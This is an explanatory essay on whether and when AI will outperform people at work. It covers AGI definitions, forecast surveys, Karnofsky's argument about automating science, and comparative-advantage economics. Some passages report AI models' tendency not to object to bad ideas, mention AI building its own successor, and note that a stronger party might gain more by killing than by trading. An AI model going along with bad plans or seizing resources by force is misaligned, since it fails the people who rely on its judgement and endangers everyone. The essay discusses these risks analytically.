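OpenAI said that finding the solutions to ten open problems would have cost about $2,000 in total (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Noam Brown of OpenAI added that the company had tried other major problems and failed, though without spending much on each, so the $2,000 seems to cover only the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. They call the published solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and add that outsiders don't know how much mathematicians guided the models.

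Despite these doubts, few individual mathematicians could match Astra across so many fields. People still clearly contribute by choosing the problems. Erdős posed the questions, Bloom decided which ones mattered, and OpenAI's staff chose what to try. None of these tests measures whether a model could choose problems as well as people do.

### Research and computer work

People's lead is easier to see in research where nobody can check the result automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), AI agents carried out two studies, and the original authors rejected both. Two studies is a very small sample, and the judges had their own ideas of what a good answer looked like. But the result agrees with METR's finding in November that models' designs for new AI tests were of no use to its staff.

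The evidence on ordinary computer work is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues' *OSWorld2.0*, a test of computer use, reported a full completion rate of 20.6% in June 2026. When Astra came out three months later, OpenAI advertised that "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." According to Understanding Robots, the company's videos showed Astra formatting legal documents and navigating the website of the Texas motor vehicle department. Videos selected by the company can show that Astra is able to do a task, but not how often it fails. The June figure predates Astra, so it doesn't measure Astra's performance either. People may still lead on long computer tasks that have to be right in every detail, though probably by less than they did in June.

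### Comparing whole jobs

Tests like these measure tasks, but employers have to decide about jobs. In November 2026, Jason Furman published a post called *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last.* It compares two jobs he held at the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president on the economy. His first was as a junior economist under Bill Clinton, and his last was as chair under Barack Obama.

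Mint's *AI advising the White House?*, a reply by a former member of the council's staff, reports that Furman would now "somewhat regretfully and sadly" use AI systems instead of hiring 20 economists. After criticism, he revised this to a skeleton staff that used AI heavily. He would still replace most of the recent graduates and graduate students, because AI could do most of their work, but he said the chair's job was safe. As evidence of AI's abilities, he cited Econvitals, a website of data, memos and research papers that he had built with AI.

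The reply argues that Furman gives the council's tasks priority over its main purpose, which is to stop bad ideas. Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, who was on the council's staff in the 1960s, wrote a memo there opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb. He often called it the most valuable thing he ever did. According to the reply, AI models tend not to object to bad ideas, while junior staff often do. Newcomers who haven't yet absorbed all of economics may notice that something doesn't make sense, and a confused look from one of them can make a team rethink a project.

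This is a good description of a contribution that no list of tasks would include, but it is less clear that people will keep their lead at it. One can specify the result of "find what is wrong with this plan" without saying who must produce it. An office could ask a model for objections to every proposal, and the model would have no career to protect when raising them. People may still be better at objecting when nobody has asked and at getting a president to listen.

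Furman has experience of both jobs, but he was giving his judgement, not reporting a measurement, and his conclusion is convenient for senior economists. He may also have different reasons for his two verdicts. He would replace juniors because a machine can produce their memos. The chair may be safe partly because the president wants a person he has appointed and can blame. If so, the job could survive even if machines gave better advice.

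Furman raises another problem, according to ПРАЙМ's *Бывший экономист Белого дома Фурман предрек замену экономистов на ИИ* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Junior economists, lawyers and bankers become experts by doing the laborious analysis that machines can now do. If employers stop hiring them, fewer people will develop the judgement that senior jobs require. People's lead in those jobs could then shrink even if machines got no better at them.

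## Where a general capability threshold would lie

An AI model might solve research-level mathematics problems but be unable to load a dishwasher. To decide whether such a model matches people overall, we need a general capability threshold, a stated level of performance across many tasks at which a system counts as matching or surpassing people. A system past such a threshold is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people who use the term set the threshold at very different levels.

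### Six definitions and one imagined system

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about two thresholds. The first is high-level machine intelligence, which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore any part of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The second is full automation of labour, which the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes as the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

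The first threshold is close to the second case of the either-or argument, in which machines dominate people across all tasks. Jurors are left out for the same reason as the title of human chess champion. But the threshold depends on cost as well as performance, and it is unclear which human workers the machines have to beat. A system that translates leases better than the average translator but worse than a specialist in property law might pass or fail, depending on how a respondent reads the question.

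The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a test with two conditions. First, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. Second, running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The test does not require a system to do physical work, match the very best professionals, or outperform people at every desk task.

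OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." "Most" could be measured by the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the money people are paid for them. The definition also leaves out skills that matter for power but that nobody buys openly.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes rating AI systems against skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system is "competent" if it reaches the median, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The ratings don't take cost into account.

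Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), take a well-educated adult as the standard and score ten cognitive abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory storage. Each counts for 10% of the total, though this weighting is a choice, as it is in any index. The definition leaves out physical skill, and a full score wouldn't show that the system could do any particular job.

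Suppose a company sells a system called Desk, which works entirely through a computer. In every office occupation, Desk outperforms 95 in 100 professionals on 95% of the tasks, and it costs three times as much as they do. It retains nothing between assignments except its own notes. In the country where it is sold, office work makes up 45% of working hours and 60% of pay.

| Threshold | Does Desk pass? | Reason |
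|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | No | It can't do physical tasks, and it costs more than people |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | No | It can't replace plumbers or nurses, and it costs more than people |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes | It meets the conditions on performance, range and cost |
| OpenAI | Unclear | It does most of the work by pay but not by hours |
| Google DeepMind | Expert, but not virtuoso | It is at the 95th percentile |
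| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Without long-term memory, it scores 90% at most |

People could agree on every fact about Desk and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Even one organisation's wording can change the answer. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes its threshold as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Desk does not meet that version of the threshold, because five professionals in a hundred are still better.

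If the price of Desk fell from three times a professional's pay to a tenth of it, office workers would have much more reason to worry about their jobs, but none of the six results in the table would change. Desk would still fail both AI Impacts tests because it has no body, and the other four tests either have no cost requirement or have one that Desk already met at the higher price.

Tests limited to desk work also leave out much of what people do for a living. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation, to identify tasks with at least 10% estimated automation potential. Of 18,786 tasks, 11,768 (62.6%) met that low bar and 7,018 did not. These estimates were made for choosing survey questions, and they count tasks, not hours or wages, so they give only a rough idea of how much work a system like Desk would not do.

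### How the date depends on the definition

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents AI Impacts' most recent survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the date for every occupation was 2098. The essay *My AI Opinions* gives 2034 for a lower threshold, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

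| Threshold | Whose forecast | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | *My AI Opinions* | 2034 |
| Every task | AI Impacts' respondents | 2042 |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's test | Superforecasters | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's test | AI experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Every occupation | AI Impacts' respondents | 2098 |

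Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of prediction. Their date and the experts' date depend on the condition in the third column, which makes them earlier than unconditional dates would be. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

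Some researchers think AI has already crossed the threshold, if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers. In it, 22.3% said there is already a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Another 43.7% expected one within five years. With only 103 respondents, these shares could easily be several percentage points off.

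The definition doesn't explain all of the differences, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's test leaves out physical work and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person, so in those respects it is easier than doing every task more cheaply. Yet the institute's experts give a later date than AI Impacts' respondents do. The institute's test is harder in other ways, because it specifies the 90th percentile and requires the panel to agree that a system has passed. But the two groups may simply expect different rates of progress.

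Forecast dates also depend on the method used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s, earlier than those from the large surveys. Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. If a respondent says 10% within ten years, 20% within twenty and 40% within fifty, her 50% date depends on how the analyst extends the curve past fifty years.

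These forecasts have moved quickly. AI Impacts' surveys asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The latest answers are nearly two years old. According to Portfolio, only 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey responded, and the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite.

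The newer panel's forecasts may also be too late. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest software task on which any AI would reach 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress the panel expected by December had arrived by 8 May. One benchmark can't show that the 2050 date is wrong, but it gives some reason to suspect that the experts' dates are too late.

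### Why every task comes before every occupation

The strangest result in AI Impacts' surveys is that researchers expect machines to be able to do every task decades before they can do every occupation. If an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Let T be the year in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and O the year in which they can do every occupation. Then O can't be later than T, so for any year y

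P(O ≤ y) ≥ P(T ≤ y)

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents the 2023 survey, reports a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. For every occupation, it reports a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. These answers are inconsistent, because they make machines less likely to outperform people in every occupation by 2047 than at every task, when it should be at least as likely.

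It may be that no individual respondent made this mistake. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of the survey's results, notes that some participants answered the question about tasks and others the one about occupations. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the project assigns versions of its questions at random. The two groups should therefore have similar opinions about AI, so a gap this large almost certainly comes from the difference between the questions.

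One possible explanation is that people take "automation" to mean adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and a contributor to *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* expects costs, laws and human preferences to cause a short delay between the two thresholds. But the survey defines full automation by what machines could do, and its definition already includes cost. A delay in adoption can therefore explain the answers only if many respondents misread the question, which is quite possible, since professional readers of the survey have done so.

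The questions also differ in more than their definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out that only the questions about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who answered about all occupations had first considered several particular ones, and someone who has just been thinking about surgeons may find it harder to imagine machines that can do every job. "Every task" is more abstract, and a computer scientist may mostly picture tasks on a computer.

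Respondents who thought about whole occupations may also have remembered contributions that a list of tasks easily omits, such as a junior economist's objection to a bad plan. If so, the date for every task is too early, because a complete list would include those contributions.

*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* says the contrast between the dates for tasks and occupations "makes no sense" and finds the date for tasks much more reasonable. The dates are inconsistent, but this doesn't tell us which one to change. The gap between them shrank from about 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, mostly because the date for occupations fell faster. Until researchers give similar answers to both questions, either date is weak evidence for when the second case of the either-or argument might begin.

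### Karnofsky's argument about order

The date when machines overtake people at everything may matter less than what they will be able to do before then. Karnofsky argues that people underestimate how capable AI would have to be to cause lasting unemployment. If AI replaced the more than 3 million truck drivers in the United States, they would look for other jobs, as workers displaced by earlier machines did. To keep them out of work permanently, AI would have to outperform them at "essentially every economically valuable task."

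He suggests that some work might remain, such as caring for people who want care from another human being and doing intricate physical work that suits human hands. People could also produce training data for tasks that AI still does badly, or interview their neighbours to collect information that is otherwise hard to get. In a richer society, more of them might work on small, picturesque farms. To leave the least employable tenth of people with nothing to do, a machine might therefore need human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skills.

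Karnofsky calls a machine that could automate science PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It would need to do what successful scientists and engineers do, but it might not need to comfort a patient or pick fruit. PASTA could therefore arrive before a machine that is better than people at every task. It might bring explosive economic growth and dangers as serious as human extinction while almost everyone still had some skill worth paying for. Karnofsky thinks people who expect the opposite order may be assuming that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for humans.

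Desk shows how this could happen. It wouldn't help a plumber fix a pipe, but a laboratory could use a thousand copies of it to write code, read papers and design experiments. If machines with those abilities were dangerous, the danger would begin well before AI reached either of AI Impacts' thresholds. A reader who commented on *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)* similarly argues that AI could kill everyone before it reaches either threshold, so forecasts of the thresholds are little help in predicting when that might happen.

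Recent AI progress mostly fits Karnofsky's order. Models are far better at mathematics than at household work, though they still do badly at open-ended research. His argument is stronger for some sciences than for others. A biologist has to grow cells and handle samples, so automating her whole job requires good robots or human assistants, whereas AI research happens mostly on computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers the possibility that AI will automate AI research before most other work.

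*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research. In one comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 had beaten them 50% of the time. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but there are reasons to think this is too high. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Anthropic is trying to automate its own research, so Clark knows the work well but has a stake in the outcome.

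If Clark is right, that system will arrive more than a decade before the date by which respondents to AI Impacts' survey put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 50%. These forecasts come from different people, so comparing them can't establish which will happen first. But the comparison shows how someone could expect a very dangerous system soon and still believe that machines won't be able to do every job until much later.

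The weaker part of Karnofsky's argument is the claim that lasting unemployment requires machines to be better than people at essentially everything, because the tasks people still do better may not provide enough jobs. Caregiving and small farms might employ truck drivers who lose their jobs, but it is less clear that they could employ most office workers over the same few years. Many would need to retrain or move, and some might never find another job.

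### What has happened to young workers

The first signs of such a problem might appear among people looking for their first jobs. Employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and beginners often do the routine desk work that current AI systems do well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement, but that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

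Karnofsky would expect the absence of widespread displacement. AI can already do a large share of the tasks in some occupations, and most workers still have jobs. The gap among young people is harder to interpret. Suppose a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer can't find a programming job and trains as a teacher. She adds to the gap in programming, but she isn't unemployed, and her move is an example of the adjustment Karnofsky describes. The study would count against his view only if it showed that people like her remain without any work for many years.

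AI may not be the cause of the gap either. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are ones people can do from home. Beginners learn partly by sitting beside experienced colleagues and asking them questions, which is harder to do remotely. Employers might therefore have hired fewer beginners in these jobs even if AI had never improved.

If AI explains the gap, beginners should lose ground even in AI-exposed jobs where everyone must work in the office, and most of all where employers use AI heavily. If remote work explains it, beginners should do better where staff are in the office, however much AI the employer uses. Both could contribute, since a manager who finds it hard to train someone remotely has more reason to give the work to a machine. At most, the gap is an early warning about one group of workers. It doesn't show that AI causes lasting unemployment before it outperforms people at nearly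 everything.

### Why no laboratory result would end work overnight

In the keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan argues that no milestone a company might achieve in the lab will "suddenly put us all out of work". A better model first has to become a useful product. Some people then start using it and find out what it is good for. Finally, organisations have to change how they work, which he expects to take decades. He thinks this last stage has barely begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

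Narayanan's main example is electricity. A factory with a steam engine used belts and gears to carry power from the engine to every machine. At first, owners gained little from electricity because they replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left the rest of the factory alone. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could go wherever they needed it, so they could arrange the factory around the flow of production. The change took about 40 years, because owners also had to change how they trained, hired and managed workers. He expects companies that treat an AI agent as a direct replacement for an employee to run into similar trouble.

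AI Impacts asks what machines could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute requires only that a system be on sale, so the dates in the table shouldn't be read as dates for unemployment. *My AI Opinions* forecasts adoption separately. It defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. Adding ten years to the essay's median date of 2034 gives about 2044, though medians don't strictly add up.

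Ten years is much shorter than the 40 that factories needed. The essay points out that AI has so far spread faster than personal computers did in nearly every respect, and that a very capable system might help organise its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, it might be able to plan a company's reorganisation and train its staff. It would still have to wait for regulators, contracts and managers who don't want to change. Narayanan allows for such an exception, saying his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, makes the future very different from the past.

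Slow adoption also delays unemployment more than it delays the dangers Karnofsky has in mind. Millions of employers have to reorganise before AI can replace most office workers, whereas automating AI research requires changes at only a few companies, whose staff understand the technology better than anyone. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

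## Who does which work when machines lead on every task

If machines are better than people at every task, and employers have had time to reorganise around them, who should do a task still depends on what each person or machine gives up by doing it. A machine that uses its compute on one task can't use the same compute on another. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, thinks people who conclude that nobody would pay a person to work are looking at absolute advantage, or who is better at each task.

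### Carrots and bananas

In Hendrickson's example, Betty is better than Adam at growing both carrots and bananas. If each spends all their time on one crop, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas.

The opportunity cost of a banana is the number of carrots the grower gives up to produce it, which is 2 for Betty and 4 for Adam. Betty gives up less, so she has a comparative advantage in bananas. Adam has one in carrots, because he gives up a quarter of a banana for each carrot and she gives up half of one. If both divide their time equally between the crops, they get 9 carrots and 3.5 bananas. If Adam grows only carrots, while Betty spends a tenth of her time on carrots and the rest on bananas, they get 9 carrots and 4.5 bananas, which is one more banana for the same amount of work time.

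Then Adam discovers a technology that makes him ten times as productive at both crops. He can now grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, so he is far better than Betty at both. But he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, while Betty still gives up 2. Hendrickson concludes that Betty should keep growing bananas and Adam carrots.

Adam can still grow some of the bananas. Suppose they want 15 bananas, which is more than Betty can grow, and as many carrots as possible.

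| Who grows the 15 bananas | Carrots left over |
|---|---|
| Adam grows all 15, and Betty does nothing | 20 |
| Adam grows all 15, and Betty grows carrots | 30 |
| Betty grows 5 and Adam grows 10 | 40 |

Betty adds 10 carrots to the total by growing carrots and 20 by growing bananas, because each banana saves Adam the time he needs to grow 4 carrots. The arithmetic would be the same if one landowner directed both. *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* therefore describes comparative advantage as a principle of optimisation, which applies to anyone deciding how to use limited resources.

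The division of work changes if Adam improves unevenly. If the technology made him 10 times as good at growing carrots but 30 times as good at growing bananas, he could grow 80 carrots or 60 bananas. He would then give up one and a third carrots for each banana he grew, fewer than Betty gives up, so the two should swap crops. Machines have improved very unevenly so far, so the tasks that suit people could keep changing.

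According to Econlib, the economist David Ricardo first formalised the idea of comparative advantage in 1817. Econlib gives the example of a weaving workshop where the apprentice winds the bobbins, although the master could do it faster, because every hour the master spent winding would be an hour away from the loom.

### The doctor and the engineer

Noah Smith applies the same reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 worth of value in a one-hour appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. But the compute that runs the AI doctor for that hour could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering instead, so using it for the appointment produces $1,000 less value.

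Seeing patients is the most valuable work the human doctor can do. If she does that for an hour while the AI does engineering, they produce $2,200 between them. If they swapped, the AI would produce $1,000 and she would produce less than $200. So she sees the patients, although the AI is five times as good at it.

Smith's case works only if the engineering firm still wants that unit of compute. If the firm already had all it could use, and the clinic could buy another unit for $300, the clinic could use AI for the appointment without taking compute away from engineering.

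### The rule for a single task

Hendrickson turns the idea into a rule for any task j. Let w be the hourly wage and L(j) the amount a person produces in an hour. Let c be the price of a unit of compute and A(j) the amount a machine produces with it. Employers give the task to a person when

w / L(j) < c / A(j)

The left side is the cost of a unit of output when a person produces it, and the right side is the cost when a machine does. In Smith's case, the engineering firm would pay up to $2,000 for the compute, so c is $2,000. A dollar's worth of medical care then costs $2 from the AI and 75 cents from a doctor with a wage of $150 who produces $200 worth of care.

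The rule accounts for opportunity cost through the price of compute. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* contrasts two worlds in which people still cook. In the first, a robot's cooking would cost $200 even if its compute had no other use. In the second, it would cost $1 if its compute had no other use, but that compute earns more in another industry. People cook in both worlds, but the robot is expensive in the ordinary sense only in the first.

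By the same rule, people might also keep part of a job. Econlib argues that a radiologist could go on talking to patients and coordinating with other doctors after AI reads X-rays better than she does, because the compute needed to replace her in those conversations could diagnose thousands of scans instead. This requires the machine's lead to be much larger at reading scans than at conversation, which is plausible but needs measuring.

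### Why some task favours people

The rule alone doesn't show that any task will satisfy it. The numbers below are invented, and the last column is the machine's output divided by the person's.

| Task | Person, per hour | Machine, per unit of compute | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing contracts | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Cleaning rooms | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Cooking meals | 4 | 12 | 3 |

Under this rule, a person is cheaper at a task when the machine's lead is smaller than c/w, the price of compute divided by the wage. If compute costs $30 a unit and the wage is $20 an hour, c/w is 1.5. Every lead in the last column is larger than that, so machines are cheaper at every task and nobody hires people.

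But these prices can't last if wages are free to change. People without work will offer to work for less, and once the wage drops below $10, c/w rises above 3 and people become the cheaper cooks. The price of compute may also rise, because employers who want machines for every task have to buy compute for all of them. If it passed $60, people would be the cheaper cooks even at $20 an hour. Hendrickson expects both changes, and he uses the second to answer those who say that companies could simply start as many AI agents as there are tasks.

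The same reasoning works for any list of tasks. As long as people are out of work, wages fall relative to the price of compute until c/w is greater than the machines' smallest lead, however large that is, and people are cheaper at that task. If people became cheaper at every task, the owners of idle compute would cut its price until machines were cheaper again at the task where their lead is largest. So if the leads differ, there are prices at which both people and machines have work.

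People can still find work when there are more workers than the favoured task can employ. Hendrickson imagines a third grower, Chris, whose opportunity cost is no lower than the others' in either crop. Chris still finds work because wages adjust. In the table, if cooking can't employ everyone, the wage keeps falling, and below $3 people become cheaper than machines for cleaning too.

Hendrickson adds that the list of tasks will grow. In a richer economy, people divide work more finely and invent new products, and low wages give them a reason to look for new work that uses a lot of labour. A longer list cannot weaken the argument, because each new task either lowers the machines' smallest lead or leaves it unchanged.

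If machines have the same lead at every task, people have no comparative advantage in any of them. *You are not a horse* points out that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage for AI would lead to production entirely by AI. If machines were three times as productive as people at every task and compute cost $30, employers would use only machines while the wage was above $10. At exactly $10, they wouldn't care which they used. People could still find work at that wage, but they wouldn't specialise in any particular tasks.

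The wage must also be able to fall. A legal minimum of $12 would leave everyone in the example out of work unless compute became more expensive. People can also decide the pay isn't worth the effort. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* notes that a generous basic income would make this more likely, and that people without one might keep working for very little. Whether machines cause unemployment or low pay therefore depends partly on what people can live on if they don't work.

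### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on several further conditions.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Machine capacity is limited | Employers add another machine wherever they would have hired a person |
| People can move freely between tasks | Workers remain in tasks where machines are cheaper |
| Dealing with the less capable party costs little | Explaining and checking the work costs more than the work is worth |
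| Property is secure | The stronger party takes what it wants without paying |
| Both sides are willing to trade | An exchange that would benefit both never happens |

Smith has always said that his argument depends on AI capacity being limited. Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith* reproduces emails from March 2024 in which Steve Newman, who had criticised the argument, pressed him on this condition. They agreed that people should have plenty of work if something limits how efficiently resources can go into making and running ever more AI, and that without such a limit, natural or legal, many people could become destitute unless governments shared out the wealth.

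The assumption about property is easy to miss because the theorem compares trading only with being left alone. A comment under *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that the theorem doesn't rule out that one side could gain more by killing the other and taking its belongings than by trading with it.

The assumptions about what it costs to deal with people and how freely they can move could fail even among willing traders who respect each other's property.

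### Errors and wasted materials

One objection in Newman's original criticism, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, is that most jobs use up something valuable, and a machine may get a better result from the same inputs. Newman wouldn't want a human surgeon to operate on him if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and he doubts that companies would let people drive delivery vans once AI drove much more safely.

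The rule can account for this by subtracting the cost of the damage from the value of the person's work. In the invented kitchen, an hour of human cooking replaces four machine-made meals at $2.50 each, so it is worth $10. If the person spoils $2 worth of ingredients in that hour and the machine spoils none, her hour is worth $8. She can still get the job, but only at a lower wage.

In surgery, the damage from human error could be far larger than any wage. If a human surgeon adds one percentage point to the risk of death, and the patient would pay $50,000 to avoid that, the human operation would have to be at least $50,000 cheaper than the machine's for the patient to choose it. A reader who replied to Newman expected price differences like this, because AI systems would be used for fusion research and curing diseases, and diverting them would be enormously expensive. This could be true,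 but only if compute is very expensive. Otherwise, errors will tend to push people out of work where mistakes do serious harm and into work such as baking, where most mistakes only waste ingredients.

Human errors don't refute the general argument as long as people do more good than damage at some tasks. But they make people less likely to keep the jobs they have now. Smith's doctor might lose her job to an AI that makes fewer fatal mistakes, even though her time is cheap.

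### When supervision costs more than the work

Newman's objection about overhead is more serious. He expects that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than he would need to explain them to a person. He would also have to find the right person and agree on a price.

In Smith's example, a venture capitalist named Marc hires a secretary even though Marc types faster, because Marc's time is worth more when he is making deals. The secretary saves Marc time only if explaining and correcting a letter takes Marc less time than typing it himself.

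Suppose a machine in the kitchen has to instruct the cook, watch for mistakes and check the meals. Each unit of compute it uses for this could have cooked 12 meals instead.

| Compute used to supervise an hour of cooking | Meals the machine could have cooked with it | Meals the person cooks | Gain from employing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 1.2 | 4 | 2.8 meals |
| 0.4 units | 4.8 | 4 | −0.8 meals |

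In the second row, the kitchen would produce more without her even if she worked for nothing. Supervising her takes 0.4 units of compute an hour, which costs $12 at $30 a unit, while machines could produce the meals she cooks in that hour for $10. A higher price of compute wouldn't help, because it would raise both costs by the same proportion. Moving her to another of the listed tasks wouldn't help either, because the compute used to supervise her could clean 8 rooms while she cleans 2, or review 40 contracts while she reviews one.

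The proof fails with these costs because it relied on wages falling until it made sense to employ people for some task, and here it doesn't make sense even at a wage of zero. *Don’t trust the robots, even if they won’t steal your job* quotes a useful test from David Oks, who is not worried about job loss. He asks whether adding a person can increase or improve what AI would produce alone. It can in the first row of the table but not in the second.

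The need for supervision also weakens the conclusion Hendrickson draws from making Adam ten times as productive. Adam's gain didn't change who should grow what, because Betty took up none of his time. Suppose the kitchen machines become ten times as productive while supervising a person still takes 0.1 units of compute an hour. That compute could now cook 12 meals, so employing a person who cooks 4 would be a loss. If the machines also became ten times as efficient at supervising, the person would still add 2.8 meals. The outcome depends on whether machines get better at managing people as fast as they get better at the work itself.

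*Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* calls such expenses integration costs and gives the example of chimpanzees, which employers don't hire because communicating with them and training them would cost more than their work is worth. The post adds that people only need to do work valuable enough to cover these costs, which is a much lower bar than being better than AI at something. That is true, but it leaves open how valuable the work would have to be.

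Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, gives a reason to think people could still trade with AI systems that are better at every task. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, whereas human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes or leave people's houses in exchange for honey. In her view, people don't make these deals because they can't tell the ants what they want or that they would pay for it. AI systems can talk to people, so they wouldn't face this barrier.

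A commenter on *Comparative Advantage and AI* argues that ants couldn't follow most instructions even if they had a language, and that people might be equally unable to understand instructions from a far more capable system. Grace answers that a simple message can be enough for a useful deal. But as she acknowledges, ants can do many things that people can't, and people might eventually have no such skill to offer machines. So the ant example shows that poor communication can prevent trade, but it is little help in judging whether good communication would be enough for trade with workers who are worse at everything.

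How the work is organised may matter more than how capable the people and machines are. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI alone did better than a person alone, combining the two tended to make the result worse than the AI's own, but a person who makes separate, easily checked products should do less harm. People can also supervise each other. A restaurant run entirely by people needs hardly any compute to manage its cooks, and its customers can judge the meal for themselves. Supervision would make human work worthless only if it were expensive even in arrangements like this one, which seems unlikely for simple goods and services. That outcome is more plausible for work inside a company that machines otherwise run at their own speed.

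### Changing jobs

The assumption that people can move to the tasks that suit them could also fail. Smith himself worries about a case in which AI takes over medicine and, ten years later, compute becomes so valuable for other uses that people should work as doctors again. By then, medical schools and the courses that prepare students for them would have withered.

People may struggle even if the change happens only once. In Persuasion's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Autor says that he, Gordon Hanson and David Dorn learned from their research on trade with China how scarring rapid change can be when it destroys career jobs or an important local industry. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* says that if AI automated many kinds of work at once, lawyers and programmers might have to search for a long time or accept lower pay. It suggests that their children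 could fare better because they could train for whatever work remains.

This optimism depends on the remaining work staying the same long enough for retraining to pay off. Suppose retraining costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises a worker's earnings by $15,000 a year. It pays for itself after four years, but if machines take over her new speciality after three, she has lost $15,000. When people expect changes that fast, many will sensibly decide not to train, and the next generation will face the same choice. The friction could then last as long as AI keeps changing quickly, rather than being a temporary problem for one group.

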